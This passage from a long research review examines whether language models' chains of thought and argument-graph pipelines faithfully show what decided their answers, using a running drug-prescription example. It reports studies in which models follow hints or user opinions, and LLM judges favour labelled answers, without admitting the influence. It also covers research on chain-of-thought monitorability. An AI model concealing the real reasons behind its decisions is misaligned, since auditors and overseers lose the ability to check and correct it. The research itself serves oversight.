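| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
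|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

The figures are based on 21,238 continuations for Gemma, 7,791 for Llama and 1,603 for the DeepSeek model. Gemma and Llama followed the false step more often on harder questions. The DeepSeek model, which was specially trained in reasoning, followed it much less often and showed no steady trend with difficulty. The clearest evidence comes from within MMLU, where every question has the same format and Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

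Difficulty does not fully explain how often a model follows a false step. Llama gets school arithmetic wrong about as often as Gemma gets the hardest set wrong, but it followed the false step far less often (12.4% against 40.9%). The kind of mistake also matters. On multi-step arithmetic problems, a changed number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, and a misleading sentence only 18.6%. Some of the published rates may be too high. When two people classified a random sample by hand, they put Gemma's rate on the hardest set at 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same.

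A step's effect on the answer also depends on its position. In Jia and Mu's data, a false step a quarter of the way through the chain led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for one three-quarters of the way through. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar method on 100 correct chains for each of three tasks and describes a "reasoning horizon". Young places this horizon 70–85% of the way through the chain, after which steps have less and less effect on the answer. The closing paragraphs of a long record of the drug decision may therefore have had the least effect on the outcome, even though a busy reader is most likely to look at them.

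Jia and Mu stress that they tested only whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the model. If a model recovers from a false step, its original chain may still have described its internal method accurately. A model that follows the false step is using the text, but something the text omits may also have influenced the answer.

### Which steps matter

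Even when a chain of thought as a whole influences the answer, most of its steps may contribute nothing, and an auditor needs to know which ones to check. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having the model finish its answer 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. They call a step consequential if the share of runs that reach the original answer changes by more than ten percentage points and the change is statistically reliable.

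In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94% because it exposed a sign error. A reader would probably consider the two remarks about equally important.

The main experiments used small models from the Qwen3 family on 180 mathematics problems, with ten responses to each. For the smallest model, only 1.8% of the steps were consequential. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to find those steps by reading the text. The best of these judges did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped when the original answer was wrong. In those cases, 55–60% of the 0.5%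 of steps that the trained models ranked highest were consequential, compared with only 8–16% when the original answer was right.

The readers in this experiment were language models, so the result does not show directly how well a doctor or a mathematician would do. The result also depends on a measure of importance that shows where the outcome was still open, which is only part of what an auditor means by a reason. A logically necessary step can score zero if the model was practically certain to write it anyway. If the system in the drug case always compares the kidney reading with the limit, that comparison would count as unimportant, although an auditor would want to see it.

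Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test, using 100 real accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had blamed the writer. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not at fault, the model gave that answer 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the suggestion. The suggestion also reduced the share of chains with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most cases the suggestion had effectively settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a chain that mentioned the suggestion only described an influence that had already taken effect.

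### Two readings of the evidence

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an explanation, because it can omit a critical cause or have no effect on the answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, takes a similar view. It describes a test in which researchers change the factors listed as decisive in the chain and check whether the answer changes as the chain implies. If the kidney reading is listed as decisive in the drug case, changing it to normal should reverse the decision.

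Other researchers study monitorability, meaning whether the chain helps a reader notice problems, which it may do even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading the chain as an imperfect but promising form of oversight, to use alongside others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain can be far more effective than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. According to Du and colleagues, 2025 work by Scott Emmons and colleagues and the evaluation organisation METR indicates that the reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to do the task.

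A chain of thought that doesn't mention a factor can be useful evidence that the factor didn't decide the case, without guaranteeing it. Suppose the consultant's opinion changes the decision in 20 of 100 drug cases, and the chain mentions the opinion in 70% of those 20 and in no others. The chain then mentions the opinion in 14 cases and omits it in 86, and the opinion changed the decision in 6 of those 86. For an auditor who reads a chain that doesn't mention the consultant, the chance that the opinion decided the case falls from 20% to 7%. At the 25% mention rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude, it falls only to 16%.

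The condition about need fits the perturbation tests, in which chains mattered more for algebra than for easy science questions. It may also explain why chains so often omit the hint in hint tests, since a model can copy an answer from a hint without written reasoning. Many of the influences that auditors worry about are just as simple. A model that needs to write out a dose calculation will probably show the calculation it used, but the patient's age can affect its answer without any written reasoning. The condition therefore gives auditors a reason to trust the chain about difficult steps, but little reason to trust it about bias.

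Current evidence suggests that chains of thought will become a weaker guide to a model's real reasons. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

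### Training models to report their reasons

If ordinary training doesn't produce faithful chains, developers could train for them directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain when a second model, the simulator, can use it to predict how the first model would answer a slightly different question. If the original question includes a hint, the different question is the same one with the hint removed. The simulator can predict the change in the answer only if the chain makes clear that the hint decided it. When a chain fails this test, the model rewrites it to state the hint's role, and the rewritten version becomes training data.

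In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks she was not. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B called the act minor and agreed with the user, without naming the user's opinion as its reason. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and would normally count as wrong, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. The model still deferred to the user, as Hase and Potts intended, because they aimed to change only the reasons written in the chain of thought, not those the model relies on.

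On a set of logic problems, the simulator could detect 87% of hint-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. A model that had merely learned to mention every hint would have produced many more false alarms. The improvement also carried over to hints not used in training, and was larger than Hase and Potts could achieve by asking the model for faithful reasoning.

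The improvement from training did not carry over to every kind of influence. Some hints argued against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect in a fake code comment. Training raised the score for ordinary hints from 34 to 72 out of 100, but the score for hints against an option rose only from 53 to 57. The score combines detection with avoiding false alarms. When Hase and Potts trained on general variations of a question instead of hints, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better chains. Training on one type of variation did not help with the other. A developer could therefore train a model to disclose that a consultant's opinion swayed it and still not know whether it would disclose the effect of the patient's age.

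A second approach avoids having to choose the influences in advance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward chains for being informative about the output, using a quantity called conditional mutual information. It measures how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. For each prompt, the model writes several chains and outputs. The reward for a chain z with output o is

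(1/length of o) × [log P(o given the prompt and z) − log(average of P(o given the prompt and each sampled chain))].

Suppose the model writes four chains about the drug, and the output is the single word "withhold". If that word has a probability of 0.9 after the chain that produced it and 0.1 after each of the other three, its average probability is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If its probability is 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because the chain made no difference. The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises changes in how the model gets from a chain to an output, so that the model cannot easily earn the reward by giving its words a private meaning.

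Anwar and colleagues tested whether this could repair chains that earlier training had shortened to save computation. A judge model rated how completely and clearly each chain of GPT-OSS-120B set out its reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4. On GPQA Diamond, shortening had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it recovered 24% of the loss. Even the larger gain is less than 0.2 points, and the rating comes from a model that reads the text, a method that Du and colleagues found unreliable for judging which steps matter. Anwar and colleagues also report that their training makes the final answer depend more on the reasoning, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

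The formula can miss reasons that the prompt already contains. Suppose the model withholds the drug from every patient over 80, whatever its chain of thought says, and outputs only the decision. For these patients, every chain leads to "withhold" with near certainty, and its reward is close to zero whether or not it mentions age. The training therefore gives the model no incentive to disclose that age decided the case.

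*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes, as a third training goal, that the steps the model's predictions depend on should be the ones the text presents as support. It reports better reasoning with no loss of accuracy. This goal is closer to the ordinary meaning of faithfulness, but it too concerns only relations between written steps, so it does not cover reasons the model leaves out of the text.

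### From average rates to a single decision

Most of these experiments produce averages over thousands of decisions, but a patient who appeals wants to know about one. An auditor cannot tell from a disclosure rate of 70% which chains belong to the other 30%. The rates also may not apply to medical records or loan files, because they come mostly from exam questions and mathematics problems, where researchers can easily tell whether an answer has changed.

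An auditor with access to the model can test the individual case instead. To find out whether age affected the drug decision, the auditor could change only the age in the file and run the system many times with each version. If the system withholds the drug in 90% of runs at age 82 and 20% at age 52, age affected the decision, whatever the chain contains. The auditor can then read the chains to see whether age appears in them as a reason. The same procedure works on an argument graph written by a language model, except that the auditor reads the arguments instead of the chains.

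The test requires the same model version and settings that produced the decision, so the institution has to record both. The test can prove that a chain omitted an influence but not that the chain is complete, because the auditor can only vary factors that someone has thought of. Changing the age alone may also produce an unrealistic patient, such as a 52-year-old with a long history of dementia, and the system's response to that file may reveal little about how it treats real patients.

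## Experiments on language models that decide through an argument graph

Computing a decision from an argument graph makes the decision reproducible but may make it less accurate. Since 2024, researchers have tested several such systems on questions with known answers, comparing them with language models that answer directly or after a chain of thought.

### The common pipeline

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide the work of these systems into four stages:

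1. *Building the graph.* The system collects arguments and determines which attack or support which. In the drug case, a language model might write one argument for giving the drug and one against.
2. *Assessing the arguments.* A language model gives each argument a base score, or the system records which arguments take priority over others.
3. *Running the semantics.* A program computes the final strengths or the set of accepted arguments.
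4. *Making the decision.* The system compares the strength of "give the drug" with a threshold, usually 0.5, or it passes the result of the third stage to a language model, which decides.

When a threshold decides the verdict, anyone can recompute it. Han and colleagues describe two systems in which a language model gives the final answer instead. ArgCheck, a fact-checking system, gives some sources priority over others and selects evidence by the grounded semantics. LLM-ASPIC+ computes a grounded extension using preferences between rules. In both, the language model receives the result before answering, so an auditor can reproduce the set of accepted arguments but cannot be sure that the model followed it. Han and colleagues tested neither system, though one of their own methods has the same last two stages as ArgCheck.

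### Arguments from the model's own knowledge

The first of these pipelines, which Freedman and colleagues call ArgLLMs, checks whether a claim is true. It prompts a language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model can decline if it finds no valid argument. The same model then rates how compelling each argument is, from 0 to 100%. A deeper version adds a supporting and an attacking argument for each of the first two. The claim's starting score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence that the claim is true. The program then computes the claim's final strength with DF-QuAD, the formula from the earlier drug calculations, and labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

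Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of inference, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The table averages their results over the seven models, using the shallower graph:

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
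| Chain of thought | 74.3% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| Model's confidence in the claim, without arguments | 72.4% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Graph, claim starts at the model's confidence | 73.6% | 66.1% | 58.1% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the pipeline performs comparably with chain of thought. This is roughly true of the last row, but the version with a neutral start is seven to eight points behind. The last row is within about a point of the third, so adding arguments to the starting confidence figure barely changed its accuracy. A larger model, GPT-4o, showed the same pattern on MedClaim, scoring 85% with a direct question or a chain of thought, 83% with a graph that started from its own confidence, and 74% with a neutral start.

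The more accurate version has a drawback for auditors, because the graph contains no reason for the model's initial confidence, even when that confidence decides the case. Suppose the model is 90% confident that the drug is right before it writes a supporting argument that it scores at 0.5 and an objection that it scores at 0.7. Starting from 0.9, the final strength is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72, and the system gives the drug. Starting from 0.5, the strength is 0.4, and the system withholds it. The auditor can therefore see that the 0.9 decided the case.

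### Arguments from retrieved documents

A pipeline can also take its arguments from documents, so an auditor can check them against those documents. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) retrieves five or ten passages about a claim and treats each one as an argument. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system discards the irrelevant ones. The model then marks which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and the system updates these strengths using the continuous form of the quadratic energy semantics, which handles cycles. If no passage is relevant, the language model answers without documents.

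Zhu and colleagues tested three GPT models on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, and RAGuard, a set of political claims with evidence from Reddit discussions. ArgRAG was the most accurate method with every model on both sets. With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages it reached these figures:

| Method | PubHealth | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Plain retrieval (the model reads the passages and answers) | 67.0% | 71.6% |
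| Retrieval with chain of thought | 64.7% | 71.9% |
| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

On PubHealth, ArgRAG scored almost 23 points higher than plain retrieval and six points higher than the model without documents. The first gap is larger because plain retrieval made the model much worse. Some of that gap may come from discarding irrelevant passages, and from answering without documents when none were relevant, rather than from the argumentation semantics.

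### Several models in one graph

Two other systems draw on several language models or several copies of one. Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, had three small models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, each write up to three arguments about a claim. They merged the arguments into one graph, had GPT-4o mini score them, and applied DF-QuAD. They used the same three kinds of claim as Freedman and colleagues. The figures for models without a graph are the better of direct questioning and chain of thought:

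| Method | Truthful | Strategy | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three small models | 71.0% | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| Merged graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Merged graph, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Here too, the starting score matters most. Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by about 13 points on average. Compared with GPT-4o mini alone, the graph scored 3.5 points higher on misconceptions and 1.0 higher on multi-step inference, but 2.7 lower on medicine. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models had too little medical knowledge. If so, their arguments led GPT-4o mini, which had more, towards wrong answers.

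*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between several possible answers. Three copies of GPT-4o mini act as experts and each propose an answer. The system builds an argument graph for each proposal, a coordinating copy scores the arguments, and the answer with the highest final strength wins. Jin and colleagues compared the system with a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt on seven benchmarks, running each prompt both once and as a vote of three. The system beat all four baselines on four benchmarks, tied with the best baseline on one, and scored less than a point below it on two. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, where the system scored 88.2% against 82.6% for the best baseline. The voting baselines were weak comparisons because Jin and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so the three votes would usually have been the same.

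ARGORA also lets a judge model override the graph's answer. The judge receives the discussion but not the graph or its scores. If it gives a different answer with higher confidence than the graph's, the system looks for a single arrow whose removal would make the judge's answer win. With the default semantics, this changed accuracy by at most half a point on any benchmark. But the system removes the arrow because of the verdict it led to, without identifying a fault in the argument behind it. The system logs its overrides, and an auditor would need that log because the edited graph alone would appear to justify the judge's answer.

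### Training through the semantics

In their 2026 work on inference-time argumentation, Freedman and colleagues train both the model that writes the arguments and the model that scores them, whereas none of the systems discussed so far trains its language models for the task. This system, described earlier, judges claims true, false or uncertain, with thresholds at one-third and two-thirds. Every claim starts with a score of 0.5, regardless of how the model would rate it directly.

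The scorer is a language model with a small extra network that outputs a base score for each argument. The extra network is first trained to reproduce the scores that the untrained model gives when prompted. The whole scorer is then trained on labelled claims. The program computes a claim's strength v̂ from the current scores, and training reduces the loss (v̂ − v)², where v is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in each score would change the loss, so nobody has to label individual arguments. Suppose a true claim has a supporter at 0.6 and an attacker at 0.5. Its strength is 0.55 and the loss is 0.45², or about 0.20, so training raises the supporter's score and lowers the attacker's. Two optional losses penalise the scorer for rating paraphrases differently and for ranking weak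 arguments above strong ones.

The language model that writes the arguments is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes more than one set of arguments for each claim, and training favours the set with the higher reward. The reward is 100 if the resulting strength, v̂, falls in the right range, and otherwise falls linearly with distance from that range. For a true claim with a strength below two-thirds, the reward is 200 × v̂/(2/3) − 100, so a strength of 0.5 gives 50 and a strength of 0 gives −100. Output that the program cannot split into supporting and attacking arguments gets −1,000. A one-sided set of arguments gets the same reward as a fair one if the verdict is right.

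Freedman and colleagues trained on 1,000 claims and tested on two other sets. The first has 750 claims, divided almost equally between the three labels. The second has 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, and because most of these are false, the figures for it give each label equal weight. The main results are for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | First set | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
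| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, best trained version | 0.659 | 0.485 |
| Graph, untrained | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Graph, trained writer only | 0.591 | 0.426 |
| Graph, trained scorer only | 0.677 | 0.460 |
| Graph, both trained | 0.668 | 0.458 |

The trained scorer shown here is the version that did best on separate validation claims. Its improvement over the untrained graph, from 0.585 to 0.677, is well outside the margin of error. Its lead over the best direct method on the first set is within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence intervals (0.643–0.712 and 0.624–0.692) overlap. On AVeriTeC, the best direct method beat the trained scorer, and even another version of it that reached 0.471. Training the writer added little. Training both the writer and the scorer was no better than training the scorer alone, perhaps because the scorer had learned on arguments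 from a different writer.

With a second model, Gemma-4-E4B, the best trained graph scored 0.517 on the first set and 0.404 on AVeriTeC, compared with 0.524 and 0.444 for direct answers. The first set may also be easier than it appears, because its uncertain claims come from a collection of debate topics and the others from StrategyClaim, so any method could do well partly by recognising the type of claim.

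The scorer could have made its gains without getting better at judging arguments. Its input includes the claim along with each argument, so it could learn to give supporting arguments high scores whenever it rates the claim as likely to be true. The model's estimate of the claim would then affect the result through the arguments' scores instead of the claim's own score.

### Debates and conflicting evidence

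Han and colleagues (November 2026) tested inputs that already contain a dispute, which, unlike an isolated claim, give a pipeline more to work with than what the model knows. They assembled 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six sets of debates. The system had to judge, for example, whether a reply changed someone's view in an online discussion, which side won a formal debate, whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, and how a Wikipedia discussion about deleting an article ended. They removed explicit mentions of the outcomes. The main language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also used Perplexity Decider, a model that scores each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

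Qnt-Arg, the paper's own method for debates, builds its graph around the speakers. For each speaker, the language model reads everything that person said and writes an argument from their point of view. These arguments form the first layer. In a second layer, the model writes one supporting and one attacking argument on behalf of each speaker, aimed at arguments in the first layer. It rates the validity of each argument separately from the validity of its link to the argument it addresses, and uses the link's rating as the link's weight. Perplexity Decider supplies the starting score for the outcome, and DF-QuAD computes the final scores.

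| Method | Correct on all six sets |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.38% |
| Chain of thought | 75.62% |
| Majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Perplexity Decider alone | 76.99% |
| ArgLLMs, one layer | 65.69% |
| ArgLLMs, two layers | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, one layer | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.41% |

The two-layer ArgLLM graph was 48.6% accurate on one set of audience-judged debates, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the Wikipedia discussions, it was 83.6% accurate, compared with 97.4% for a direct answer.

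The comparison is somewhat unfair to ArgLLMs, because Han and colleagues fixed the claim's starting score at 0.5, the weaker option in Freedman and colleagues' own tests. In a like-for-like comparison, with a neutral starting score and a single rating for each argument and its link, Qnt-Arg scored 72.37%. That is almost eight points above the two-layer ArgLLM graph, so basing the arguments on the speakers helps considerably, but it is two points below a direct answer. Rating arguments and links separately raised accuracy to 74.75%, and using Decider's starting score raised it to 76.72%, so either feature on its own was enough to beat the direct answer. The two-layer method beat Perplexity Decider alone only when it used both features.

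The full method gave 31 more correct answers than Perplexity Decider alone, a lead of 1.42 points. The gain came from cases where Decider's confidence was below 0.8. Where its confidence was at least 0.8, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, so it must have produced a net gain of 39 correct answers in the other cases. A hospital might conclude that a graph is most useful for close decisions, although the evidence comes from debates, not prescriptions.

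Han and colleagues also retested ArgRAG on three fact-checking sets. Their own method for this task, Qlt-Arg, treats each passage as an argument and asks a language model which passages contradict each other. A scoring model rates their credibility, and the more credible passage of each contradictory pair attacks the other. The program computes the grounded extension, and the language model then answers after reading all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted ones. The results with ten passages were:

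| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| Plain retrieval | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg only if the semantics rejects a passage | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

ArgRAG scored lower than plain retrieval on all three datasets, with both five and ten passages, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. The models and datasets both differed, so the cause is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that newer models are harder to mislead with bad passages. In the original test, plain retrieval made the models less accurate than they were with no documents, but here it raised accuracy on AVeriTeC by ten points.

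For 73% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset, the grounded extension contained every passage, so listing the accepted passages gave the language model no extra information. Han and colleagues therefore added a filter that switches to plain retrieval in those cases. The filtered version beat plain retrieval in all six settings, by 0.17 to 3.08 points. They designed the filter after analysing results on the same three datasets, so its benefit still needs confirming on new ones. On CONFACT, the filter lowered accuracy.

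### Why generic pipelines lose accuracy

The neutral starting score is the most consistent cause of lower accuracy, appearing in the experiments of Freedman, Ng and Han. A language model asked directly can use everything it has learned about a claim, but a graph that starts at 0.5 uses only what the model puts into a few short arguments and their scores. Designers can recover the lost accuracy by starting from the model's own estimate, but the record then contains an unexplained number.

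Asking a language model to argue both sides can also mislead, because it can write a persuasive argument for almost any claim. If the arguments for and against a plainly false claim both score 0.8, they cancel out, and the verdict then depends on small differences between scores. Qnt-Arg reduces this problem because its first layer follows the actual speakers, each of whom may support or attack the outcome, instead of requiring one argument on each side.

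When the evidence comes from documents, an argument graph reduces each passage to a label and a number. In ArgRAG, with every passage scored 0.5, three unrelated passages that support a claim outweigh one that contradicts it, whatever their quality, and the claim ends at 0.75. ArgRAG remained well below plain retrieval even when Han and colleagues gave it model-estimated scores, so equal scores explain only part of its lower performance. Much of the rest may come from the labels, which discard detail that a model reading the full text can use.

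One CONFACT question, whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's esophagus, shows what a better-suited graph can add. A news headline described a burn, but the article attributed the tear to vomiting. With plain retrieval, the model answered yes. Qlt-Arg rated the article's text as more credible than its headline (0.62 against 0.40), so the text attacked the headline, and the model correctly answered no. The graph resolved a real conflict, and the model could still read the passages. But because the model produces the answer instead of the graph computing it, an auditor cannot establish from the record that the accepted passages caused the answer.

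### Computing cost and model size

Applying the semantics takes almost no time on graphs this small, and most of the time goes into writing and scoring the arguments. A direct answer takes one request to a language model, while the ArgLLM pipeline takes five with one layer of arguments and 13 with two, if the model also rates the claim. *ArgLLM-App*, the public version, limits users to two layers but allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, so there can be as many as 72 arguments to write, score and read.

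Extra layers in the argument graph have improved accuracy only slightly. When two models wrote the arguments, Ng and colleagues' system sent GPT-4o mini about 3,800 tokens per claim for a one-layer graph and 12,400 for a two-layer graph, but the second layer raised accuracy by only about one point. They estimate that scoring several arguments in one request would cut the number of tokens by about 70%. Freedman and colleagues' scoring model took less than half an hour to train on three high-end graphics processors, while their writing model took 11 to 19 hours and improved much less.

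Most of these experiments used small models, typically with 4 to 9 billion parameters, or low-cost commercial ones such as GPT-4o mini. Jin and colleagues report one case in which a graph compensated for a model's smaller size. Three experts based on a 14-billion-parameter model recognised an invented ransomware report as fake, while GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it as real. This was a single report, written to contain the kind of flaws the experts found. Han and colleagues used a more recent model but switched off its extended reasoning, so their direct and chain-of-thought figures may understate how well it can perform without a graph.

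## Tests of where an argument graph can misstate or omit reasons

A system can use an argument graph to reach accurate verdicts and still omit what decided them. Freedman and colleagues call their trained system's verdicts faithful "by construction", but the verdicts are faithful only in the procedural sense that they follow from the arguments and scores, regardless of how the language model produced those inputs.

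The guarantee does narrow the search for hidden influences. If the rule is fixed, information in a patient's file can affect the decision only by changing the graph. It can change which arguments the model writes, which of them count as attacks or supports, how high the model scores them, or the option's starting score. If a language model gives the final answer, the information can also affect that answer directly.

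### A hint test on the drug case

Researchers could run a hint test on a graph much as they do on a chain of thought. In the drug case, suppose the graph has the guideline s at 0.8, the kidney objection b, and no argument about a mislabelled sample. The scoring model reads the whole file and gives b a base score of 0.9. The final strength of a is then 0.45, and the system withholds the drug. Someone then adds to the file that a senior doctor favours the drug. The model lowers b to 0.7, the strength of a rises to 0.55, and the system gives the drug.

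The two graphs contain the same arguments and arrows and differ only in the base score of b. Neither includes an argument about the senior doctor. An auditor who recomputes the second decision will find no mistake and conclude that the guideline outweighed a fairly strong objection about the kidneys.

This case is constructed, with numbers that make the decision flip. No published experiment appears to have run a hint test on an argument graph, so nobody knows how often such a flip would happen. The closest evidence comes from language models that act as judges, a job much like scoring arguments. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers and give a short reason. They attached an invented label to each answer, such as "new (2025)" or "old (1950)", and then swapped the labels.

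On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of cases and still shifted by 37 points, while Qwen3 235B mentioned them in 57% and shifted by 32. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points without ever mentioning a date. The judges also preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as another person's, which is close to the case of the senior doctor. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier experiment of the same kind, the judges never acknowledged any label.

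A graph may give an auditor even less information than these judges did. Freedman and colleagues prompt the scoring model to reply with a percentage and no explanation, so the auditor has no stated reason to examine.

Their design is safer in another respect, because the scoring model receives only the claim, one argument, and whether that argument supports or attacks the claim. A remark elsewhere in the file can affect the score only if an argument repeats it. A chain of thought lacks this protection because the model that writes it reads the whole prompt. But without the file, the scoring model cannot assess how serious a low kidney reading is for this patient. The model that writes the arguments would also still have to read the file, and the senior doctor's remark could lead it to call the reading "slightly low".

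A hospital could test its system for this. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a standard called cue invariance, under which changing a label while the text stays fixed should change neither a judge's decisions nor the measurable properties of its explanations. In the drug case, the hospital could have the model score the same arguments many times with the senior doctor's remark, without it, and with an irrelevant remark in its place. If only the senior doctor's remark changes the score of b, it is influencing how the model scores arguments, whereas if the scores stay the same but the decision changes when the model writes new arguments, the influence is on the writing.

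*Walk the Talk?* (2025) offers a broader test and applies it to three language models' ordinary explanations. The test identifies which concepts in the input most affect the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions them. In the constructed case, the senior doctor would rank high among the causes but would not appear in the graph.

### Which arguments the model writes

Some graphs omit reasons because the system limits how many they can include. Dejl and colleagues note that the original ArgLLM pipeline allows each argument at most one attacker and one supporter, a limit their own system removes. Suppose the patient's file supports two objections, the kidney reading at 0.7 and a drug interaction at 0.5. Their combined attack is 0.85, the strength of a is 0.475, and the system withholds the drug. If the pipeline keeps only the kidney reading, the strength of a is 0.55 and the system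 gives the drug.

Without the limit, the number of arguments matters. Freedman and colleagues let the model write as many arguments as it considers correct. In one comparison, they gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so the verdict depended only on how many arguments the model wrote on each side. This method was 55.5% accurate on their first test set, against 58.5% when the untrained model scored the arguments. On the AVeriTeC fact-checking set, the accuracies were 40.5% and 40.6%.

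If a claim and all its arguments start with a score of 0.5, two supporting arguments and one attacking argument bring the claim to 0.625, which counts as uncertain. A third supporting argument raises it to about 0.69, which counts as true. A model that already leans towards the claim might be more likely to write that third argument, and a reader would see three reasonable supporting arguments but couldn't tell that the model favoured the claim from the start.

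Models can also lose objections when they condense a long record. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs of European Parliament debates with graphs of summaries written by language models. A provision calling for the EU to continue a programme to improve regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the full debate, 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's summary, and 0.89 in the summary by the smaller Claude Haiku, which had reduced the opposition to a single argument. In Haiku's summary of that debate, no provision had a strength within 0.1 of its strength in the full debate. Some of the difference may be measurement error, because Haiku also built the graphs and was only 68% accurate at labelling how arguments relate.

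Designers can use critical questions to look for missing objections, but a program that works from argument schemes must first recognise which scheme an argument uses. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment in which BERT, an early language model, chose the correct scheme out of seven only 27.5% of the time. Vasileiou and colleagues report that larger models now recognise schemes well after seeing a few examples, but smaller ones are still inadequate.

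*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 argumentation tasks, five of which cover schemes, fallacies and unstated assumptions. On those five, the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged an F1 score of 0.56 out of 1 (F1 penalizes both missed and false labels). Telling it to think step by step lowered the score to 0.47. Newer models may do better.

Other researchers skip the scheme and have the model write the questions directly. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) provides about 5,000 hand-labelled questions for testing this and compares 11 models. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won a 2025 competition at the Workshop on Argument Mining. It used two small open models, one to propose questions and one to select the most relevant. If the second model discarded a question about the patient's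 other medicines, a graph built from the remaining questions would omit it, so an audit record should include the discarded questions. A system that does well in such a competition asks useful questions, but it may still miss some that matter for a given patient.

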